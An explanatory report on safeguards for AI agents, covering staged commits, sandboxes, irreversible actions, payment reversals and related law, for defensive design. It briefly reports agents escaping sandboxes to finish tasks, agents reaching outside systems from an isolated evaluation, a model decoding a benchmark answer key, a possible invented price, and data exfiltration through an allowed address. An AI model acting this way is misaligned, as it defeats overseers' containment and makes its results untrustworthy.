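The researchers also tested rollback on five scenarios, three times each, in which an agent had made unwanted changes to a folder. Cordon restored the folder in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 runs. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands typically left 73 differences behind, and the task could not continue in any run. When the researchers added a command that removes leftover files, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 runs, but Git still failed the scenario in which the agent had changed a file's permissions.

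### Is staging only confirmation moved to the end?

Holding an agent's changes before they take effect helps only partly, because someone still has to approve the result. If a consultant runs ten small tasks a day and each ends with a similar list of changes, she may soon stop reading the lists.

But she makes one decision about finished work instead of 200 decisions about single tool calls. The invented example from earlier sections shows how much this could be worth. An agent takes 200 actions, two of them are wrong, and each uncorrected error does $500 of harm. Each prompt costs $0.50 and each reversal $10. Suppose she catches 13.6% of errors when she answers prompts, as in Anthropic's test, and 39% when she spends $10 of her time reviewing the result, as in Dissanayake's.

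| | If every action is reversible | If no action is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | $964 | $964 |
| Stage everything, review, then commit | $620 | $620 |
| Act at once, review, then undo | $628 | $1,010 |

The staged review is cheaper than the prompts if it catches more than about 5% of the errors. It is hardly better than undo when undo works, because it only saves her from having to reverse the errors she finds. Its main advantage is in the second column, where it is too late to review a change after it takes effect. Checkpoints could be enough for a consultant whose agent only edits files, but if the agent also sends email, she has a good reason to use an outbox.

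The 39% figure is the weak point because it comes from people who were checking one short program at a time. Nobody knows whether the consultant would read a list of 200 changes as carefully, and she might approve a large batch as carelessly as a small one. If she did, every change in the batch would take effect, rather than the single action that a confirmation prompt lets through. Cordon's tests don't settle this because fixed policies, rather than people, answered the approval requests.

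Smaller batches may help. If she split the work into four reviews and each still cost $10, she would spend $30 more, which would be worthwhile if she caught at least three more errors in every hundred. Another reviewer may help too. According to GitHub's *review copilot output*, if a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work doesn't count towards them. This seems sensible, because that person may miss a mistake in their own plan.

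### When the agent needs a reply

Suppose the consultant needs 40 printed workbooks for a workshop on Friday. She asks an agent to email a supplier for a price, order the workbooks if they cost less than $700, and tell the client when they will arrive.

If the outbox holds every message until the task is finished, the supplier never receives the enquiry and the agent never gets a price. The agent might stop there, or it might make up a plausible price and stage an order using it, which would look complete in the list of changes. Cordon's rule has the same consequence, because the enquiry can't leave before the commit and the agent can't prepare the order until the supplier answers.

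Users of GitHub's outbox run into this as well. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together*, a guide to GitHub's system, explains that a workflow has to finish before its held actions produce any results, so later steps that need those results have to go into a separate workflow. The consultant's task can be divided in the same way:

- Monday, 10:00 am. The agent drafts the enquiry. She approves it, and it goes out.
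- 3:00 pm. The supplier offers 40 workbooks for $560 and holds the price until noon on Tuesday.
- 3:05 pm. The agent stages the order, an entry in the budget and a message to the client.
- Tuesday, 9:00 am. She reviews all three together and commits them.

She now makes two decisions, but the first is easy because sending an enquiry has almost no downside for her. If she rejects the order, the supplier will still have the enquiry, and she can only write again to say she is no longer interested.

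Sun and colleagues' design uses this kind of division, releasing effects after each cycle of exploring, acting and checking. The more often a task depends on outside replies, the more commits it needs. If an agent had to negotiate with the supplier over ten emails, staging would amount to confirming each email.

### When the staged copy goes stale

Between Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, a colleague may edit the workshop's attendee list. If he corrects a spelling mistake, the order is still right, but if he adds five people, 40 workbooks are too few. Atomix, described in the previous section, would discard the staged order in both cases, because it checks whether anything the agent read has changed.

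*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of check with a more specific one on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. The first check compared version numbers, which go up whenever anybody edits a record. The second looked only at the facts that made the action safe. When the intervening change was harmless, the version check blocked 80% of the actions and the specific check blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe action under the conditions it was meant to cover. The 80% depends on the mix of harmless changes the researchers chose, so it may be quite different in practice.

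The specific check protects only against problems its developer anticipated. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that its list of conditions didn't cover, and it missed all five. For the workbook order, the list might require 40 attendees, a price below $700 and an offer that is still open, but the order would go through even if the workshop had moved to another city.

The version check can fail if it relies on the language model to report which version it read. Some models often gave the wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the changed record's version, so unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when the harness recorded the number itself.

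Code branches go stale too. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) repeated the merge for about 107,000 pull requests from coding agents and found that 27.67% conflicted with other changes to the same code. The rate was about 10% for the smallest requests, which typically changed two lines, and nearly 30% for those that changed about 25. The study leaves out pull requests that people had successfully merged, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower. It also doesn't compare agents' code with code written by humans. Git reports a conflict only when edits overlap, so two changes can merge without a conflict and still not work together.

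### What the delay costs

Waiting can cost money even if nothing goes out of date. If the consultant doesn't look at the order until 2:00 pm on Tuesday, the offer will have expired, and the supplier may charge $640 instead of $560. If she misses the deadline one time in four, the delay costs her an average of $20 per order. Holding orders is worthwhile only if her review prevents more than $20 of harm per order on average. It would do so if, more than once in every 28 orders, she caught an error that would have wasted the whole $560.

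## Which confirmations can a sandbox replace?

A sandbox can replace a confirmation if the command running in it can't reach anything the user would mind losing or revealing. Unlike staging, a sandbox lets an agent's changes take effect at once, so nobody has to wait for a review. But it doesn't protect the files inside it, and an agent that has to email a client or publish software must be able to reach outside it.

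Suppose the consultant asks an agent to draw charts from a survey. The agent writes a script, runs it, fixes an error and runs it again, perhaps 30 times. If the script can only read the survey and write to an empty folder, and has no internet access, the worst it can do is leave bad charts in that folder. She would gain very little by approving each run.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works without confirmation inside its sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond the boundary, according to OpenAI's manual page *Sandbox*. In effect, the user approves the boundary once instead of approving each command.

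### Three levels of isolation

A program can open a file or connect to the internet only through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in whether the agent's commands use the same kernel as the *host*, meaning the rest of the user's computer.

The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of operating-system rules for one program and anything it starts. The kernel refuses any request that breaks them. macOS has a built-in tool for this called Seatbelt, and Linux users can install one called bubblewrap. The program still runs among the user's own files. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a command in Claude Code's version can by default read nearly everything on the computer, not just the folder it can write to.

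In a container, the agent sees only the folders someone has connected to it. The container still uses the host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for a program to escape.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine before it can touch the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker, a small kind of virtual machine that starts in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job a new one.

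The ratings of setup effort below come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

| | What the agent shares with the host | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on one program | The kernel, and all files that no rule blocks | Low |
| Container | The kernel and any connected folders | Medium or higher |
| Virtual machine | Any connected folders | High |

The table's ranking by strength is less certain than it may look. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than small virtual machines but finds Seatbelt harder to rank, because its relative strength depends on the kind of attack.

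For ordinary mistakes, the kind of sandbox hardly matters. An agent that mistakes the folder "old" for clutter deletes it with a normal request, and all three kinds of sandbox allow this if the agent can write to the folder. A separate kernel helps when an attacker, or the agent itself, is trying to escape. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an evaluation that was meant to be isolated. Prasakis cites the incident as a sign of how hard it is to confine powerful agents.

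### How Anthropic and OpenAI draw the boundary

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its products describes all three levels. The company chose among them based partly on whether the user could judge a request to cross the boundary.

Claude.ai runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers and keeps the files only for the session. The agent can't damage the user's files because it can't reach them, but this also limits the work it can do. Claude Code uses operating-system rules to restrict the agent on the programmer's own machine. Programmers can usually read a shell command, so it is reasonable to ask them to approve one that would cross the boundary. Cowork's users are office workers who may not know what a command does, so Anthropic put that agent in a virtual machine, whose boundary doesn't depend on their answers.

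Cowork's virtual machine had drawbacks. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond. Anthropic moved the part that calls the model outside and kept running code inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but the logs don't provide live monitoring.

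OpenAI uses two of the three levels. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's computer runs under operating-system rules that let it write only to the project folder and temporary folders, with no network access by default. The cloud version runs in containers. It can use the network and any stored passwords while installing software. OpenAI removes the passwords before the agent starts work, and the agent is then offline unless the user allows network access.

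Codex also partly takes reversibility into account. It recommends automatic editing only in folders under version control and suggests read-only access elsewhere. It also keeps the project's Git repository read-only, so a sandboxed command can't delete the history the user would need to restore a file.

### How many prompts disappear

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced Claude Code's sandbox, reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Claude Code's users approve about 93% of prompts, so they would probably have approved most of the ones the sandbox removed.

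*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it.

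These numbers aren't comparable because Cursor counted how often agents stopped, while OpenAI counted actions. Some of OpenAI's 9,280 actions might not have needed approval even without a sandbox. All three companies sell the agents they measured. Independent measurements of how many prompts a sandbox removes are hard to find, as are measurements of how much harm it prevents.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a different way of reducing prompts, and its results show why the harm needs measuring too. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the study counted both the prompts and the unrequested actions that got through. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer of those actions than approving each action did. People often set their rules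 to "ask", then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. The experiment tested rules about consequences, not a sandbox, so it doesn't contradict the 84%.

In the invented example from earlier sections (200 actions, two $500 errors and $0.50 per prompt), a sandbox that removes 84% of the prompts lets 168 actions run without a prompt. If the errors are spread evenly, those actions do $840 of harm on average when nothing stops them, which gives some idea of how much harm the sandbox would have to prevent.

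| Share of errors the user catches in prompts | Cost of asking about the 168 actions | Share of harm the sandbox must prevent to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study of paid testers | $810 | About 4% |
| 90% | $168 | 80% |

A sandbox doesn't have to be very protective to be better than confirmation prompts that people barely read. To be better than prompts that someone reads carefully, it would have to prevent most of the harm, which it can do only if most of what the agent could damage is outside the sandbox.

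A sandbox also can't replace confirmations for people who don't use one. Of the 68 users of coding agents whom Prasakis surveyed, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. Current and former users complained most often about networking and having to set up their tools again, and nearly as often about sharing files with the host. The survey is only a rough guide, because Prasakis recruited people mainly through his own contacts, a third of the respondents worked in security, and he was developing a sandbox himself.

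### What stays exposed

The sandbox makes the consultant's folder less safe in one respect. Without it, she would have seen a prompt before the agent deleted "old". Anthropic explains that when the sandbox is on and its automatic approval mode is selected, commands that stay inside the boundary run without a prompt. The software still shows a prompt before deleting the home directory or other critical locations, but "old" is an ordinary folder, and Claude Code's checkpoints wouldn't restore it.

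Claude Code's settings let a user forbid writing to a particular folder, so she could narrow the sandbox by protecting "old" and leaving the rest writable, if she remembers that the notes are there. It may be easier to make the whole project read-only and give the agent one new folder for its results, but then the agent couldn't tidy the project.

Data can also leave through a destination that the sandbox allows. Most sandboxes with internet access use a list of permitted addresses. Cowork needs access to Anthropic's own service, and an outside researcher showed that a user's files could go to someone else's account there because the address was permitted. Anthropic now also checks that the request belongs to the user's own session. It concluded that people misunderstand these lists, and that permitting an address permits everything a program can do there, including uploading files.

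This risk is more serious if the agent can read far more files than it can change. A command that can read most of the consultant's laptop and contact one carelessly allowed website could reveal her tax records without changing any files. Anthropic therefore argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access.

Confirmation may not help when the user wants the command to run. In an exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that would send login details to an outsider. Anthropic reports that Claude carried out the instructions in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Limiting which files Claude could access or where it could send data could have stopped this, even though the request came from the user.

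A sandbox doesn't keep the files Claude reads private from the company that runs the model, even if it blocks all other internet access. Anthropic points out that these files and the user's prompts still go to Anthropic or another model provider.

The last exposure is the agent's use of real credentials, which engineers can keep outside the sandbox. With *Tracekit Box*, the agent has only a placeholder, and a program on the host replaces it with the real credential when a request goes to an approved address. The agent therefore can't reveal the credential, but it can still act with it, for example by emailing the consultant's notes to the wrong client.

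Limiting what the credential can do helps more. In Claude Code's cloud version, a program outside the sandbox checks which branch of the code the agent wants to change before adding the real credential. An agent that can only propose changes on one branch needs fewer confirmations than one that can change the published version.

### Approval at the door

A tighter boundary is safer but makes the agent less useful. Haugland found that even routine steps in building and testing software often need unexpected permissions. At first, Cursor's agents kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked. They recovered better once Cursor told them which restriction had blocked a command and when to ask for more access.

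People can also respond to a restrictive sandbox by turning it off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to full access, which has no sandbox. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that began with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python script can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the sandbox's protection.

One way to avoid both extremes is to find out which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for testing the permissions that a software project requests for a coding agent, which removes them one at a time and checks whether the agent can still complete the task. This can identify unnecessary permissions, but some necessary ones will always be dangerous.

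An agent that deploys software has to change a running system, and one that answers customers has to send messages. Each needs some access outside the sandbox, and somebody has to decide what it may do there. For the consultant's charts, the sandbox removes nearly every question. If she asks the agent to answer ten clients, it can look up prices and write drafts without asking, but she still has to decide whether each of the ten emails should be sent.

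Fixed rules can replace some of these decisions. In an example from *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, agents that manage a company's servers may not delete running programs and must propose the change for review, so a staged change replaces the request. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) allows Codex to contact expected addresses, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A sandbox that asks for approval before an agent acts outside it may still produce fewer prompts than having no sandbox. At the ratio in OpenAI's snapshot, an agent that takes 200 actions would need approval about 14 times. With so few prompts, people might stay as alert as Anthropic's paid testers were early in a session, but even then the testers refused the dangerous command only about 17% of the time. People might also pay more attention to the remaining prompts because a larger share of them matter,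 but most of these also appear routine in Trębacz's snapshot.

In that snapshot, a second agent reviewed the 720 requests in place of the user, approving 713 and refusing seven. The working agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of requests in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its task. The paid testers did far worse, but the tests were different and OpenAI was measuring its own product. This kind of reviewer is also never shown what happens inside the sandbox.

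If the reviewer receives many harmless requests to act outside the sandbox, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends changing the sandbox's boundary before making the reviewer more lenient. For example, a user could add a folder for temporary files to the places where the agent may write. The agent would then no longer need approval to write there, and the reviewer would remain as strict about other requests.

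### Rehearsing in a simulated environment

Engineers also use "sandbox" for a simulated environment, where an agent can practise on invented customers and a fake mail server. A sandbox for real work contains real files, and losing them matters. In a simulation, the agent can delete every customer record without harming anyone, so it needs no confirmations as long as the simulation has no connection to the live system. For remote tools that it hasn't reviewed, Anthropic recommends that users test with fake data first.

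*Sandlock* (2026) describes a "dry run" in which a command runs, the user sees its effects on the files, and the software then commits or discards them. Staging changes in this way differs from a rehearsal because the user approves the changes the command actually made. After a rehearsal, the agent has to do the task again under real conditions.

One reason the real run may go differently from the rehearsal is that invented data is usually tidier than real data. Suppose a consultant has an agent rehearse sending payment reminders to 20 imaginary clients. Her real list has two clients called Maria Lopez, and the agent sends one of them the other's invoice. The rehearsal couldn't reveal this problem because nobody had thought to include two clients with the same name.

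Dangerous situations are also rare, so testers have to invent them. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because ordinary work at OpenAI contained too few dangerous ones. Such tests can measure how a reviewer handles the dangers the testers thought of, but not how often those dangers occur or what else might go wrong.

The live system may change after the sandbox rehearsal. Anthropic warns that the owner of a remote tool can change how it behaves at any time after the user approves it. The agent may also treat a test differently from real work. Anthropic has seen a Claude model recognise the benchmark it was taking and decode the answer key. A good score obtained that way is weak evidence of how the model would do a customer's task.

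Even a perfectly realistic rehearsal leaves some uncertainty. If an agent answers 100 invented emails without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as nearly 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, or about 30 wrong replies per 1,000 real emails.

Cursor tested its sandbox on an internal benchmark, but Haugland writes that such tests gave only limited information, so the company released the sandbox slowly and collected user feedback. The consultant could similarly approve the first 50 real replies herself. If they include an awkward case like the two Marias, she may catch it before the email goes out.

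## Which agent actions cannot be undone?

An agent's action can't be undone if reversing it requires something the user doesn't have, such as a copy of a deleted file, access to the changed system or the cooperation of whoever received a payment. Some everyday actions are irreversible, including sending an email. The user's options for dealing with such an action depend on what is missing.

### Where researchers draw the line

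*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if the agent's software can't restore the earlier state on its own. Its examples are sending an email, posting to a public channel, making a blockchain transaction and deleting a file from storage that the software doesn't control. *Revisable by Design* (2026) is narrower, counting an action as irreversible only if no compensating action exists or it would cost too much. A hotel booking with free cancellation is irreversible under the first definition, because the hotel has to cooperate, but not under the second. The first definition is more useful for designing a checkpoint, and the second is more useful just after a mistake.

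*POLAR* (2026) gives each action a score between 0 and 1 instead. An action with an exact inverse gets its full weight. If compensating for an action loses something, the score is the weight multiplied by (1 − loss). For example, booking a flight scores 0.85 if the full weight is 1 and the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.15. An action that is reversible only under some condition, such as a deadline, keeps its full weight while the condition holds and then drops to zero. Actions that use something up or have external side effects always score zero. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, which a later section describes.

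None of this tells the user what to do next. For that, it helps to sort irreversible actions by the reason they resist reversal:

| Reason | Example | Nearest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agent emails the consultant's interview notes to a client | Ask the client to delete them |
| Transfer | It pays the wrong translator | A refund or a dispute through the bank |
| Destruction | It deletes the only copy of the notes | Write them again from recordings or memory |
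| Lost access | It deletes the only administrator account | Ask the service provider to restore access |
| Physical change | It has 400 workbooks printed instead of 40 | Sell, reuse or recycle the extra copies |
| Reliance | It hires a subcontractor by mistake, and she turns down other work | Correct the error quickly and perhaps pay for her loss |

Destruction is the easiest of these to prevent, because the software can save a copy first. But an agent that can also delete the backups can make the loss permanent.

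Lost access can be easy or impossible to restore. If the agent removes its own administrator rights, it can't give them back to itself, but another administrator can restore them in a minute. If it encrypts a folder and loses the only key, the files are still on the disk, but nobody can read them.

Today's agents probably rarely make physical changes, but Anthropic found a group of tool calls that involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Some of the activity in its data may have been simulated. A robot can undo a move by putting the container back on its shelf, but it can't undo the fire that may start if it drops the container and the sodium gets wet.

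Even a perfect restoration may not undo the effects of an action if someone has already relied on the action. A consultant can delete a subcontractor's booking from her calendar and leave no trace of it, but the job the subcontractor turned down because of that booking has gone to someone else.

### Why email recall stops at the edge of an organisation

When a consultant emails a client, her mail server passes a copy to the client's mail server. Deleting the message from her "Sent" folder removes only her copy. To recall the message, her mail system would have to delete it from the client's mailbox.

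A company can recall an email sent between its own employees because it controls both mailboxes. Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message* therefore requires the sender and recipient to have Microsoft 365 or Exchange accounts in the same organisation, and it excludes messages to or from Gmail and Hotmail addresses. Microsoft gives "privacy and legal reasons" for not recalling messages sent outside the organisation. Recipients might object if recall worked everywhere, because a supplier could quote a price, change its mind and remove the quote from the customer's inbox.

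An email can be impossible to recall even if the recipient hasn't read it. Hammack (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to recall a group email that had gone to the one person who wasn't supposed to see it. That person was away until Monday, but a moderator replied that an email to someone outside the organisation couldn't be recalled, even if it was unopened.

Microsoft reports that its newer recall feature succeeds on average more than 90% of the time for messages sent within an organisation, compared with 40% for the older one. But the newer feature also removes messages that people have already read, so a successful recall does not mean the contents stayed private.

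Public posts are harder to undo, because nobody knows who has a copy. Every reader's device downloads the post to display it. The site may have emailed it to followers, and a search engine or web archive may have stored it. Deleting the post removes only the original, but it stops new readers from finding it there, which is still worth doing quickly if 20 people have seen it and 2,000 would have seen it by evening.

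How much can be repaired also depends on what the message contained. If the agent sent a client the wrong price, a correction may fix nearly everything. A correction doesn't help when the agent has leaked a secret, so the best remedy is to make the secret useless. The user can do this with a password by changing it before anyone uses it, but not with the name of someone who gave the consultant an anonymous interview.

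### Who can send a payment back?

Once a payment reaches an account that somebody else controls, the sender can get it back only if the recipient agrees or an intermediary can take it back without their consent. Payment methods differ mainly in whether such an intermediary exists. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" feature for agents, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo than changes to a company's own records.

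**Credit cards** have the strongest intermediaries. If the consultant disputes a charge, her card's issuer can credit her account and recover the money through the merchant's payment processor. The merchant agreed to this when it chose to accept cards, so it can contest the dispute but can't refuse to take part. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that helps merchants fight disputes, US Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The cardholder has to report a billing error within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve it.

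**Bank debits** from a consumer's account come under Regulation E, which also covers debit cards. The consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer depends on how soon they report it. Chargeflow puts the limit at $50 if they report it within two business days and $500 after that. A consumer who doesn't report it within 60 days of the statement can be liable for all later unauthorised transfers.

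**Instant transfers** are much harder to reverse. On FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, a transfer is final when it settles, usually within seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't require its return. A consumer may still have a claim against their own bank if the transfer was unauthorised, but that doesn't help someone who approved a payment to the wrong person.

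Businesses have less protection. The law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that state law governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. Under that law, if a bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorised. If someone stole an agent's login details and emptied the consultant's business account, she could well have to bear the loss.

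**Blockchain transfers** usually have no intermediary who can reverse them. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep, and a *stablecoin* is a token on it meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, discusses x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins without human involvement. Payments settle instantly, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse them. Many companies that issue stablecoins can freeze or unwind transactions, but most do so only at the request of a court or the authorities, so they are unlikely to step in when an agent overpays for an ordinary purchase.

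| Payment method | Who can return the money without the recipient's consent | Main US time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer, after a dispute | 60 days from the first statement showing the charge |
| Debit from a consumer account | The consumer's bank may have to refund an unauthorised transfer | Two business days for the lowest liability, 60 days from the statement to avoid unlimited liability for later transfers |
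| Instant transfer | Normally nobody, although the consumer's own bank may owe a refund if it was unauthorised | Final on settlement |
| Stablecoin | Sometimes the issuer, usually on an official request | No general right to reversal |

A successful payment dispute returns the buyer's money but doesn't fully restore the earlier situation. The merchant loses the sale, usually pays a fee, and may have already shipped the goods. For the buyer, the dispute resembles an undo because it moves the loss to the merchant.

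### When the agent bought the wrong thing

Most of these rights protect people from payments they didn't authorise, but when an agent makes a typical mistake, the user did authorise it to buy something. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Because the consumer gave the agent access to the account, the payment may count as authorised under Regulation E, in which case the protection for unauthorised transfers would not apply.

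The closest official guidance covers cards lent to people. If a consumer lends a card to a relative who spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use it. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a user who gives an agent their credentials is responsible for the result. Chargeflow cites two other analyses that consider it unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a person who has been lent a card, and in November 2026 it found no guidance from the US consumer finance regulator. Until a court or the regulator decides, a user would be unwise to rely on getting the money back.

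A credit cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. Goodwin also expects people who simply dislike the agent's choice to present it as a delivery problem, and in practice the merchant would bear the loss.

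Card companies have started to write rules for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), the 24 October edition makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does. The agent may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set, instructions must have an expiry date, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

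The published rules set no separate procedure for disputing an agent's purchase, so the ordinary procedures apply. Visa leaves some confidential material out of its public rulebook, so there may be unpublished guidance. But the payment processor Worldpay also says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it is largely unresolved who pays when a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud.

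Even a fair dispute procedure would need evidence that may not exist. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* describes a hypothetical user who lets an agent make purchases "under $500 at travel merchants" and gets the wrong flight. The card was valid and the price was within the limit. To settle the dispute, someone would need to know what the user asked for and why the agent chose that flight, but a 120-day order confirmation records neither.

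American Express has promised something closer to undo. It announced in April 2026 that it would "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. According to its page *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered and must have sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted to buy. The company promises to publish a list of registered agents later. If it interprets "error" generously, this would be the most useful protection for the person with the wrong filter.

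European lawmakers have focused on having agents ask for confirmation first. Article 26 of the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would require providers to let consumers choose whether an agent asks them to confirm every contract, some contracts or none. Consumers would keep their existing rights even if they chose no confirmations. The proposal isn't law, and the European Parliament and member states may change it. Britain's Treasury has consulted on whether its payment rules need to change for agents, but it hadn't published a response as of 16 November 2026.

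OpenAI also relies on confirmation for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November. Users approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, and must approve it again if an important detail changes. Under its terms, OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it to.

### A legal right to cancel some errors

People can sometimes legally cancel a transaction that software can't reverse. Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states, gives individuals a limited right to do this. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act. The Act's term "electronic agent" covers much more than AI agents, including ordinary online shops that accept orders automatically.

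Suppose the consultant orders workbooks herself on a supplier's website and types 400 instead of 40. Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, which is that state's version of section 10, she can avoid the order only if the supplier's system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of it, she must also meet these conditions:

- She promptly tells the supplier about the error and that she didn't intend to order 400.
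- She takes reasonable steps to return the workbooks, or to destroy them if the supplier asks her to.
- She hasn't used them or gained any other benefit from them.

Under the words "prevention or correction", a supplier can offer either confirmation or undo. It could show the buyer the quantity and ask her to confirm it, or let her change the order for an hour afterwards. Either one would probably end her right to cancel under this rule. But the supplier can't remove that right through its terms and conditions, because the parties may not vary the rule by agreement, as Justia's *Section 28-4909* shows for the District of Columbia.

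The rule helps her much less if her own AI agent orders 400. It covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent, but she typed the right number and two programs handled the rest of the order. She would have to rely on her contract with the supplier or on the general law of mistake, which may give her a weaker claim.

Another part of section 10 might fit better. It applies when two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it. That party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following the procedure. For example, the consultant and her supplier could agree that each side's software will check every order against a stated budget. If her software does this and the supplier's doesn't, she may not be bound by an order for 400 that the supplier's check would have caught.

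Cancelling the order legally means that she doesn't have to pay for it. The supplier still has 360 workbooks that nobody wants.

### How many of an agent's actions are irreversible?

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, which is still the best estimate available. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 calls from the public API that other companies' software uses to access Claude, and about 8,000 of them appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call from its context, such as the earlier conversation.

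Anthropic validated Claude's classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting customers' data by hand. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests. For example, an agent that appears to email a customer may be emailing a fictional one, so the 0.8% figure may overstate how often agents take irreversible actions in real work.

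The mix of work matters more. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a programmer's agent may edit a file 50 times before it does anything outside the computer. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, agents that make many small edits carry more weight than agents that finish a job in three steps. For an agent that answers customers' emails, 20% or more of the calls could easily be irreversible. The sample also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

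Even when irreversible actions are rare, many tasks can include one. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 200 tool calls takes 1.6 irreversible actions on average. If these actions were spread at random, about 80% of such tasks would include at least one. They are probably more concentrated, since some tasks consist mostly of sending messages and others involve only files in the project folder.

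Whether this small share does most of the harm depends on how bad the irreversible errors are. In the invented example from earlier sections, 1% of actions are wrong, and users reverse 90% of the reversible errors for $10 each and suffer $500 of harm from each of the rest. Among 1,000 tool calls, 992 are reversible, and their errors cost $585 on average. The other eight cost the following:

| Harm from one irreversible error | Average cost of the eight irreversible calls | Share of the total cost |
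|---|---|---|
| $500 | $40 | 6% |
| $7,300 | $584 | 50% |
| $20,000 | $1,600 | 73% |

So irreversible errors cause most of the total harm only if each one does about 15 times as much harm as an ordinary uncorrected error. A duplicate meeting reminder wouldn't be that harmful, but a leaked customer database or a large transfer to a stranger could be far worse.

The calculation probably understates the problem, because an irreversible action often comes at the end of a task and makes earlier mistakes irreversible too. Suppose the consultant's agent works through 25 steps to produce a budget and then emails it to the client. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the budget contains at least one error is about 22%. She could have corrected any of those errors in the spreadsheet before the agent sent the email.

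### Irreversible actions can be harmless, and reversible ones dangerous

An agent cannot unsend a message that says "See you on Thursday" or one that leaks a medical record. Nobody needs to undo the first message, because it does no harm even if the agent sends it twice.

The opposite case, where undoing an action leaves harm behind, is more dangerous. An agent might change a network setting at a hospital and cut the wards off from their medication records. An engineer could restore the old setting 40 minutes later, leaving every computer exactly as it was, but by then a nurse who couldn't see a patient's allergies might have given him a drug that put him in intensive care.

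Anthropic's study provides some rough evidence that reversibility and severity differ. Claude also rated the risk of each tool call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). These are average scores for groups of similar calls. The last column isn't from the study and describes the typical case.

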